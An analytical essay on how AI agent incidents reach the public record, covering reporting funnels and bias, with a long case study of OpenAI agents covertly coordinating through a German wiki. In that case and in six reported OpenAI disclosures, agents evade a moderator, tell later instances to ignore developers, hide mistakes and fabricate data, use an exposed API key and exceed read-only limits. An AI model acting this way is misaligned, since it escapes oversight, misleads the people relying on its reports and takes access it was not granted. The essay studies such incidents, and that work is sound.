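# News reports and company disclosures as evidence of AI agent incidents

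## What an agent incident is and how it becomes public

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps and with little human input. A chatbot that only suggests a command for clearing space on a hard disk is not an agent, but the same language model becomes one if it is connected to the disk and can run the command, check the result and decide what to do next. Companies and private users use agents for software development, research and online shopping, and occasionally an agent does something that nobody asked it to do.

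Few people outside the company or household concerned see this happen. Everyone else learns of it from news stories, company statements, users' posts, and databases that draw on all of these. The public argument about how often agents misbehave rests largely on this material. Several things have to happen before a stranger can read about an incident, and they are far more likely to happen for some kinds of incident than for others.

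### Incidents, hazards and misalignment

An agent incident is an event in which an AI agent takes an action its operator did not intend or authorise, whether or not harm follows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a clear example that Buck Shlegeris made public in 2024, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable.

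Many published definitions of an AI incident are based on harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment (full wording in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports submitted by volunteers, also includes events that nearly caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats this split between realised and potential harm as an unsolved problem for the field. A harm test gives regulators the threshold they need for intervening, but it is less suited to studying agents. If an agent copies files it had no permission to read and then does nothing with them, it has caused no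 known harm, but the event is still good evidence about how agents behave.

A hazard is an event or condition that could have led to harm but, as far as anyone knows, did not. In 2025 security testers found that an email containing malicious instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent reveal sensitive user information without the user noticing. The weakness was a hazard because the people who exploited it were looking for flaws. An agent can cause an incident and a hazard at once, as the one that copied the files did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "hazard" only for dangerous conditions and calls an event that could have done harm a "near miss". Anyone who compares two counts therefore has to check which of these events each one includes.

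Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. During a test of one of OpenAI's agents, for example, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests that its code was supposed to pass. An agent incident can happen without misalignment. If the software that links a model to its tools garbles a sensible command and deletes the wrong folder, the operator has an agent incident even though the model behaved as intended.

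Misalignment can also occur without an agent taking any action. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI's account of the episode is a primary source, meaning a document from someone with direct knowledge of the event, such as a company's incident report, an affected party's statement, a log or an investigator's report. A newspaper article about OpenAI's account is not a primary source. Someone with direct knowledge may still be unsure of the cause, and OpenAI wrote only that several changes in combination "may have played a part".

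### Who can see what

Public evidence about agent incidents comes from six kinds of source, and each has a different view of the event.

- Companies that build or run agents can read the agent's logs and often its chain of thought. They publish incident reports, blog posts and system cards (a system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, which comes out with the model).
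- Affected parties can observe what reached their own systems or accounts, but usually not the instructions under which the agent was working.
- Outside investigators can observe whatever records the company or the victim lets them examine, and can check one set against the other.
- Journalists can interview several parties and obtain documents, and seldom have the logs.
- Users who post about an agent can observe one session, the one on their own screen.
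- Incident databases are public collections of incident records, usually compiled from news reports. Their editors can observe patterns across many cases, but only in what other people have already published.

Even a company that has the logs can miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of them. The analysis covered service faults in general, so the figure applies only loosely to agents that exceed their authority. Still, an agent that does the wrong thing with ordinary commands is hardly easier for a monitor to detect.

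Adding more observers helps get incidents reported, and aviation offers a rough measure of how much. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed.

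Nothing comparable exists for AI agents, and few primary sources are public. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from the organisations that had built or deployed the system involved. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have such a response, so the record of the rest consists of other people's accounts.

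### The stages an incident must pass

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident's route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. In an invented example, a software company tells its coding agent to tidy up a test folder, and the agent also deletes a customer's backup.

1. Detection. Someone has to be in a position to notice. If the customer never needs the backup, perhaps nobody does.
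2. Attribution. Someone has to recognise the loss as an AI failure. If the agent works under an employee's account, the first suspect will be the employee.
3. Recording. Someone has to write the event down or save the logs, and the record has to survive the next routine clean-up.
4. Disclosure and reporting. The record has to reach a person who will report it. The company may tell the customer and no one else.
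5. Capture. The people or software behind a database have to find the report.
6. Scope. The event has to fit the database's definition. If the company restored the backup within the hour, the case may qualify as a near harm for the AI Incident Database and fall short of the OECD's definition of an incident.

It takes time, and some luck, for an incident to become public. The disclosure lag is the time between an agent's first unauthorised action and when that action is made public. Because of this lag, the most recent months of any record are less complete than earlier ones.

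In the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, harm is most likely to become public when it is acute, dramatic, novel and plainly due to AI, and when its victims are well-resourced, vocal and English-speaking. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral until the company issues a statement, and a self-driving car in a fatal collision that a regulator investigates. Harm is least likely to become public when it builds up slowly and spreads thinly, in places and sectors with little oversight. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises the residents of certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern. Cases that people can detect but struggle to attribute or disclose, such as algorithmic bias that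 emerges through litigation, fall in between.

None of these examples involves an agent in the strict sense, but the same contrast applies to agents. An agent that wipes a start-up's database while the founder watches is likely to become a news story, unlike one that makes small unauthorised changes to a bank's internal code for three months. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of posts on the social network X about AI systems that appeared to scheme against their users, gives some of the reasons. Professional developers often cannot share transcripts because of confidentiality, and less technical users may not realise that what they saw was worth mentioning. If much agent use takes place inside companies, then much of what goes wrong is unlikely to become public.

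Research on other AI harms also suggests that public records miss some incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a single reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate risk disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI actors. These are researchers' judgements about the limits of their own data. They are plausible, but nobody has a list of the missing incidents to test them against.

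Formal investigation does not remove the problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a compilation of air accident records, is a useful comparison.

According to a working paper of the International Civil Aviation Organization, investigators had published a final report on only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023.

### What a count is made of

The number of incidents in a record depends on three quantities:

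recorded count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × inclusion probability

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which an incident could have happened, for example the number of agent runs. Incidents per unit of exposure is the rate at which agents actually go wrong. The inclusion probability is the chance that an incident which happened ends up in a given public record, and it is the product of the stage probabilities:

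inclusion probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the share of incidents reaching a stage that get through it. The result is an average, so actual counts will vary around it. Mengesha and colleagues object to raw incident counts because such counts mix the three quantities, and build a method for estimating harm and exposure separately.

The equation also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as one incident. If a faulty update makes the same agent delete files in 400 customers' accounts, that could be one incident or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list this choice among the field's open problems.

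Epidemiologists have long used the same arithmetic. A case of food poisoning appears in official statistics only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor orders a stool sample, the laboratory identifies the pathogen, and someone notifies the health authorities. *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, an Australian study, multiplies the probabilities of these four steps to get the "notification fraction". Dividing the number of reported cases by this fraction gives an estimate of all cases. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* corrects American laboratory counts in much the same way.

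The method works because researchers can estimate the separate steps, but for agents those steps are mostly unknown. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that nobody can tell by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

To see how much the stages matter, suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year. For simplicity, detection here includes attribution and recording, and indexing includes capture and scope.

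| Stage | Share that passes | Incidents left | Incidents left if disclosure rises to three fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Companies detect them | 1/2 | 500 | 500 |
| Companies disclose them | 1/5, then 3/5 | 100 | 300 |
| Journalists report them | 1/2 | 50 | 150 |
| Databases index them | 40% | 20 | 60 |

At the start, the inclusion probability is 2% and the record contains 20 incidents. When companies become more candid, it contains 60, although the agents behave exactly as before. The count would also reach 60 if people ran three times as many agents, or if agents went wrong three times as often per run, and an analyst couldn't tell from the count alone which of these had happened. If the cause was candor, an analyst who still used the first year's multiplier of 50 would estimate 3,000 incidents when there were still only about 1,000.

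The calculation assumes that every incident is equally likely to enter the record, which is unlikely to be true. In the Australian study, the researchers expected severely ill patients to be more likely to see a doctor and have a test, so they examined the effect of different symptoms. In a second invented example, there are 10 severe agent incidents and 990 minor ones. Each severe incident enters the record with probability 0.8 and each minor one with probability 0.01. On average, the record contains 8 severe incidents and 9.9 minor ones, so severe incidents make up about 45% of the record even though they are only 1% of all incidents.

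Correcting such a record requires separate multipliers for severe and minor incidents, which means knowing the probability that each kind is recorded. The record includes about one incident in 56 overall, but multiplying its 8 severe cases by 56 gives roughly 450, when the true number is 10.

### Selection bias and description bias

Reporting bias is any systematic difference between the incidents that happen and what people report. Sociologists learned to separate two parts of it when they used newspapers to count protests. *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes selection bias, which comes from editors choosing a few events out of many, from description bias, which comes from how a story portrays the event it covers.

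A record can cover few incidents and still be free of selection bias. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, point out that a sample of 5% of events would be no problem if it were truly representative. The 20 records left from 1,000 incidents would fairly represent the mix of incidents, within the limits of so small a sample, if every incident had the same chance of inclusion. The record in which severe cases make up 45% has almost the same rate of coverage but badly distorts the mix.

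To measure selection bias, a researcher needs a second list of events that does not depend on the news. *Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in two newspapers and on three television networks. The size of a demonstration and the media's current interest in its subject best predicted whether it was covered. *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print* (Myers and Caniglia, 2004) instead used newspapers from across the United States to list civil disorders in 1968 and 1969. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* together had covered fewer than half of them, and a disorder's intensity and distance were among the factors that determined whether it was covered. Outsiders have no list of agent incidents comparable to the police records. The closest equivalent is the developers' own monitoring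 data.

Description bias takes three forms in the protest literature: omission, misrepresentation and framing. In the invented case of the deleted backup, a story might leave out that the company had given the agent far more access than it needed. It might say that the agent deleted the live database rather than the backup. Or it might get every fact right but present the event as a machine revolt.

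Earl and colleagues find that newspapers are fairly accurate on "hard news" (the who, what, when, where and why of an event), and that most errors there are omissions. "Soft news", meaning impressions and inferences, is less reliable. They add that mistakes are more likely when a reporter depends on participants or authorities with a stake in the outcome, as reporters covering AI companies often do.

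The cause of an agent's action often has to be inferred. When an agent deletes something, readers usually most want to know whether the cause was misalignment, a badly set permission or an attacker's hidden instruction. Ezell and colleagues argue that determining this requires activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, which public incident data mostly lack. A news story can therefore report the deletion accurately but give the wrong cause, and a database that relies on the story will contain the same mistake.

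### Three questions to put to a record

One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of incident has happened, however many others went unrecorded. Description bias and the account's distance from a primary source matter here, but the probability that an incident is recorded does not.

To estimate how often agent incidents happen, a reader needs to know how much agents are used and how likely an incident is to become public, and usually knows neither. Public reports can only establish a minimum. If the reported cases are genuine and none is counted twice, at least that many incidents occurred.

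Is it becoming more frequent? This is easier in one respect, because an unknown inclusion probability drops out of the comparison as long as it stays the same. Between two years,

change in recorded count = change in exposure × change in incident rate × change in inclusion probability

where each change is the ratio of the later value to the earlier one. If the last ratio is 1, growth in the count beyond growth in use reflects a real change in how often agents go wrong.

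There are reasons to doubt that it is 1. News attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer, according to research that *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for agents, describes two opposing pressures on the number of reports in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but familiarity makes each new incident seem less worth reporting. According to the study, the growing under-reporting probably far outweighs the extra attention. If so, a flat count could hide a rising number of incidents.

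## How companies decide which incidents to disclose

Somebody at a company has to decide whether to disclose an incident. Most other things that keep incidents out of the public record happen without a decision, as when a log expires or nobody notices a missing file. Outsiders seldom see how a company makes this decision, but they got an unusually good look in September 2026, when independent researchers disclosed an incident that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had reportedly known about for weeks.

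### The DseWiki case

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Willison (2026) gives the main dates from the researchers' report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made their first test edits on another wiki on 11 May 2026 and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator took the pages for spam and cleaned them up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. It stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

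The agents were doing timed web research tasks. From the second round on, they had far less time to answer, and some received questions that other agents had already answered, according to the German news agency dpa in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. So they left answers on the wiki for one another. OpenAI had given them read-only web access, but the wiki's old software accepted edits through the type of request that a browser normally uses to fetch a page. When the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ".

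Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the pages in late August with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and the four researchers wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software a visitor could write to with a simple fetch request. Its answer included early wikis and, when asked for examples, it named UseModWiki, the software that runs this type of site.

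Reuters first reported the story on 4 September, and NDTV carried it in full. The researchers told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by agents. Other accounts of the same research give roughly 17,000 posts or 18,000 messages, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* adds that the agents used 3,700 different names.

The researchers had three main reasons for thinking that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half of the users had names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the activity in the server logs came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly after the episode. The first two clues are weak on their own, since anyone can choose such a name and Azure has many customers. The visits are stronger evidence, because OpenAI's staff had little other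 reason to keep returning to a dormant German wiki. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed on the social network X that the agents were its own, but did not comment on the details.

When OpenAI found out is less clear. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity and met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. A spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison rightly calls this denial quite narrow. It covers only the legal team and this incident, while Reuters' sources described resistance to a wider investigation, and not only from lawyers. The denial and the sources'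 account could therefore both be true.

Some evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from server logs rather than anonymous sources. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, according to the Russian article *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026). The agents' activity fell to zero a day later, and Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down. If he is right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki nearly eleven weeks before the public did. But that person may have had no say over disclosure, and an engineer who stops a misbehaving training run may not think of it as an incident.

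The allegations also became stronger as the story was retold. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, writes that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. In the version NDTV carried, the sources are people "familiar with the matter", who may or may not be employees, and they describe resistance to a wider investigation rather than pressure to stay silent.

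According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the episode because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

The first reason depends on what counts as a hacking attempt. The agents replaced the wiki's front page nine times, opened an account with nearly the same name as an administrator's, and discussed ways of injecting malicious scripts into the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that the tampering amounted to a hacking attempt. OpenAI disagreed. Reasonable people could argue either way, but OpenAI was classifying an event that could embarrass it.

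The second reason does more damage to the public record. If a company publishes only the first case of each kind because later ones are no longer new, its disclosures will show which kinds of behaviour exist but give almost no information about how often each occurs.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it before or after Reuters published its story. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

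### Who speaks first

As with DseWiki, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a package repository for the Ruby programming language, only after third parties had reported it publicly, according to CNA. In the days after the DseWiki report, outside researchers found traces of agents on 12 more websites, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites well after the first report.

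A similar case followed a month later, on 5 October, when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. In *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, Januschewsky (2026) stresses that the news came from the affected operator, not from OpenAI.

Other developers have disclosed incidents without waiting for outsiders to reveal them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed such incidents months after they happened.

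In each case that outsiders reported first, the agents had left traces on servers that belonged to someone else. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered an agent that misbehaved entirely within the company's own systems, so for those incidents the public depends on what the company chooses to publish.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

In its statement on the wiki, OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing misalignment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as writing that it was "past time for us to define standards". Eleven days later, on 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports.

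Until then, OpenAI had no fixed procedure. It called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, because it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or had added them to a system card. An example is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which appeared on 20 July and describes failures the company saw while using a long-running model internally. Before publishing it, OpenAI had paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access, so readers learned of the problem and the remedy together.

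OpenAI's new procedure defines misalignment broadly, as any behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push* adds that the framework covers training, testing, evaluation and deployment, and that future reports will deal with unauthorised actions, coordination between models and attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI considers a case worth reporting if it could help other developers spot the same problem, reveals a weakness in a safeguard or challenges an assumption about how models behave. It does not promise to publish every odd output, but says it leans towards publishing when it is unsure whether a case matters.

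*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a disclosure process in which everyone involved works for OpenAI. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether the incident should be made public. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs more investigation. An employee who thinks an incident should be disclosed but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

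The teams put each case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, generally involving third parties | None fixed |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating. Security, legal obligations and responsible disclosure (the custom of giving an affected party time to fix a flaw before it is made public) can all delay further details. A finished report describes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. OpenAI can publish this report before anyone has fully explained or stopped the behaviour.

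That last rule is probably the biggest improvement on the old practice, since a company can nearly always find something more to investigate. The framework's weak point is its third track, which has no deadline. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone there, and DseWiki, which also involved someone else's website, seems to belong there too. If so, the case that prompted the framework would have had no deadline under it. The same goes for what Wikimedia reported in October, so OpenAI's silence before that report did not necessarily break any promises it had made three weeks earlier.

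### The first six reports

The reports that came out with the framework describe a varied set of behaviours:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family inserted instructions into its own working summaries, the notes from which a model continues a long task. One told the next instance to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked.
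- A model looking for a county's earnings figures searched public code for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for online services, and used one without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up.
- Models twice uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. In one case the model already had the right answer to a question about lakes and wanted a web page that it could cite.
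- Models in separate training runs used Artifactory, an internal software repository, to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together on a spreadsheet uploaded it to a public service so that the others could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these cases. Nobody outside the company had published them, and several would have been nearly impossible to find from outside. OpenAI warned that the reports were a first set that did not cover all known cases or the full range of severity, and that they could not be used to estimate how often models misbehave.

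The dates are almost as informative as the behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates OpenAI discovered several of the cases, and the Romanian Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* adds when some of them happened. The table lists these cases alongside incidents that outsiders or other companies made public.

| Case | When agents acted | When the company noticed | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
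|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July 2026 | Weeks before publication, according to Reuters' sources | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers, through Reuters |
| RubyGems | – | – | By 16 September 2026 | Third parties |
| Wikimedia | – | – | 5 October 2026 | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April 2026 | – | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Upload for a citation | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
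| Shared spreadsheet | April 2026 | – | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Exposed API key | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Hidden mistakes in GPT-5.6 Sol | During training | 9 July 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Astra-family summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |

OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour that it had observed in the last six months. The oldest case, an upload for a citation, dates from October 2025, but it was included because OpenAI counted from when it saw the behaviour, and the upload went unnoticed for about seven months.

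OpenAI discovered the API key case on 25 May and published it 114 days later. If the framework's new deadlines had applied then, and the teams had judged that the case needed only a minor investigation, the report would have been due around 10 June.

### Reasons for silence and reasons to publish

A company that has found an incident has several motives for keeping it quiet, and not all of them are discreditable.

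Legal exposure is an obvious reason for companies not to disclose incidents. An admission can be used in a lawsuit or by a regulator, and nobody yet knows how courts will divide liability when an agent does damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier, which suggests that its contributors think legal uncertainty is one reason companies stay quiet. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, a plan it has since delayed.

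Companies also have their reputations to consider. Reuters published its story in the week when OpenAI was launching GPT-6 Astra, a model whose chain of thought, by the company's own account, reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. News of agents that had hidden from a moderator would have been awkward during the launch. That does not prove that anyone withheld the news for this reason, and Reuters' sources pointed to the fallout from Hugging Face instead.

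An unfinished investigation is a better excuse for delaying disclosure. A company that publishes early may make mistakes and have to revise its account. OpenAI has updated its technical report on Hugging Face to say that the message board its agents set up in Artifactory did not involve exploiting any vulnerability. But the first accounts of most accidents are incomplete, and readers can cope with a notice marked as preliminary.

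Protecting affected parties can also justify delaying disclosure. A detailed account of how agents wrote to old wikis would also show people how to vandalise them. But this justifies a delay only until the company has warned the operators privately and given them time to act. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for its silence about DseWiki.

One reason to disclose an incident is that it helps other developers. Any company that gives its agents "read-only" web access by allowing only fetch requests may have the same flaw in its controls, and can fix it only if it knows about it. A more self-interested reason is to influence regulation. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the company hoped its reports would help inform shared standards and regulations. If a developer writes the first standard, later ones have a good chance of adopting its definitions and deadlines.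 Disclosure can also make a company more credible. OpenAI argues that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders can examine, and that argument is more convincing when the company publishes such evidence itself.

The last motive is to get in before a leak. Willison finds the idea of a cover-up baffling for this reason: the evidence was sitting on dozens of public websites, so why would OpenAI try to hide it? A rough calculation suggests an answer. Let D be the cost to the company of disclosing an incident, E the cost if someone else exposes it, and q the chance that someone does. On these terms alone, silence is cheaper when

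q × E < D

Being caught (E) usually harms a company more than disclosing the incident itself (D). Even if E is three times D, staying silent does less harm on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. In June 2026 a company could easily have believed that nobody would read a dormant German wiki. By mid-September, volunteers were searching the web for its agents and insiders were talking to Reuters, so it would have been foolish to assume an incident would go unnoticed.

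This doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI made the calculation. The simplest explanation may be that the company had rules for security breaches and none for anything else, so nobody had the job of deciding whether to publish. That would fit its complaint about missing standards and, reasonably well, the accounts of Reuters' sources. Fear of a leak also doesn't explain all of the September reports, because several describe events that only OpenAI could see.

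### Why a company that searches harder looks worse

A company can disclose only what it has found, and companies differ in how hard they look. For example, if company A monitors most of its agents' logs, company B waits for complaints, and both publish half of the incidents they find, A will probably disclose more incidents even if B's agents cause just as many.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
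| Incidents that happen | 400 | 800 |
| Share that the company detects | 60% | 5% |
| Incidents detected | 240 | 40 |
| Incidents disclosed | 120 | 20 |

Company B has twice as many incidents as Company A, but its public record is one sixth the size. A journalist, insurer or customer who ranked the two by their disclosures would put them in the wrong order. Even if B published every incident it found, the order would still be wrong, because B would show only 40 incidents against A's 120.

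The September reports contain hints of the same effect. OpenAI discovered the upload for a citation and the misuse of the API key on the same day, 25 May, although the two events happened about seven months apart. Someone may have searched old records that day or switched on a new monitor. Otherwise, both cases might still be unknown, and OpenAI would appear to have had fewer incidents. The company told Axios that it had previously lacked sufficient controls to catch such incidents. As those controls improve, its incident count should rise for a while even if its agents behave no worse.

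Rates can mislead for the same reason. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra. These figures suggest that the behaviour became about eight times rarer, if the monitor caught it equally well in both models. Astra's chain of thought is less informative about misbehaviour than its predecessors' were. This may not matter much, because the monitor was checking summaries rather than chain of thought, but some of the drop could still be due to the monitor missing more cases.

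Outsiders' searches further skew comparisons between developers. The DseWiki researchers started looking because of a breach by OpenAI's agents, and the agents they found often had OpenAI in their names. Agents from a developer that had not been in the news would have been much harder to attribute, and perhaps to notice, if they had posted under random names from an unremarkable server. OpenAI's long list of incidents therefore reflects its agents' behaviour, its own monitoring and the attention of many volunteers, in unknown proportions. A developer with no published incidents may have well-behaved agents, poor monitoring or a policy of not disclosing incidents.

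To compare two companies fairly, a reader would need to know how many agent runs each had, what share of its logs each checked, what method it used, and how many real incidents that method misses. A company could estimate how many it misses by planting known examples in its logs and counting how many its monitors catch. Better still, one outside team could search both companies' records using the same method.

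As long as the public sees only incident counts, companies have an incentive to monitor less, because a company that finds fewer incidents has less to disclose and looks safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a voluntary, anonymised database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the system through which NASA collects aviation safety reports. Companies could then report what they find without raising a public count under their own names. However, nobody could use such a database to tell which developer's agents cause the most trouble.

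## What published disclosures leave out

A company that publishes an incident chooses how much to disclose. It can name the model, describe the agent's instructions and release the log, or it can say only that an agent exceeded its permissions and that engineers have fixed the problem. Several groups have tried to measure how much information outsiders don't see. One looked for details missing from published incident reports, two for incidents missing from companies' reports to investors, and one for missing safety information about the agents.

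### Manifold's ledger of agent incidents

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, keeps a public list called the Agent Incident Ledger. On 30 October 2026 it contained 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026 and range from agents escaping sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) to supply chain compromises (tampering with software that others install).

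The median disclosure lag was 70 days. Manifold gives a median of 20 days when counting from the discovery of the incident. These two medians don't determine the median time companies took to notice an incident, which could be more or less than the 50-day difference between them. Suppose companies notice one incident after 60 days and publish it 10 days later, notice a second after 10 days and publish it 20 days later, and notice a third after 5 days and publish it 100 days later. The median lag is 70 days and the median from discovery is 20, as in the ledger, but the median time to notice is only 10 days.

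The 20-day figure also depends on whose discovery counts. For DseWiki, the delay was 75 days measured from the first visit by an OpenAI-linked address, but a week or two measured from when the outside researchers found the pages.

Detection times in cybersecurity offer a rough comparison. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that the median intrusion investigated by the security firm Mandiant in 2025 went undetected for 14 days. Organisations that detected the intruder themselves took about nine days, and those that heard about it from someone else took 25. But Mandiant measures the time until detection, while Manifold's 70 days run until publication, so the comparison can't show that AI companies are slower than other organisations.

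Manifold's figures mostly describe a short and unusual period. Of the 59 incidents, 42 became public from July 2026 onwards, when OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had prompted people to look for similar cases and companies often published several at once. If the ledger counts OpenAI's six September reports separately, six of its 59 lags depend on a single publication date. Publishing a backlog of old cases makes the median lag longer. But the slowest disclosures of recent incidents were still to come, and leaving them out makes it shorter. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so 70 days may not be the normal time a company takes.

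Timing does not explain the missing details as easily. The public record included the exact model and version for only 12% of the incidents (about seven) and a full account of the root cause for 24% (about fourteen). It was incomplete for 92% of what Manifold calls core details, such as the model version, the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent works under) and the reasoning settings. Manifold found no published transcript or log for any incident.

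If a disclosure leaves out the version, readers can't tell whether two incidents involved the same flaw or whether a later release fixed it. They also can't check the company's account of the cause without the system prompt or a log.

Some of these percentages make the disclosures look worse than they are. The 92% counts partly described setups together with those that nobody described. A missing root cause may also mean that the company published before it knew the cause, which OpenAI's new framework explicitly allows. A company that publishes a notice within six business days will do well on Manifold's lag measure and badly on its root-cause measure, and it would be odd to penalize the company for that.

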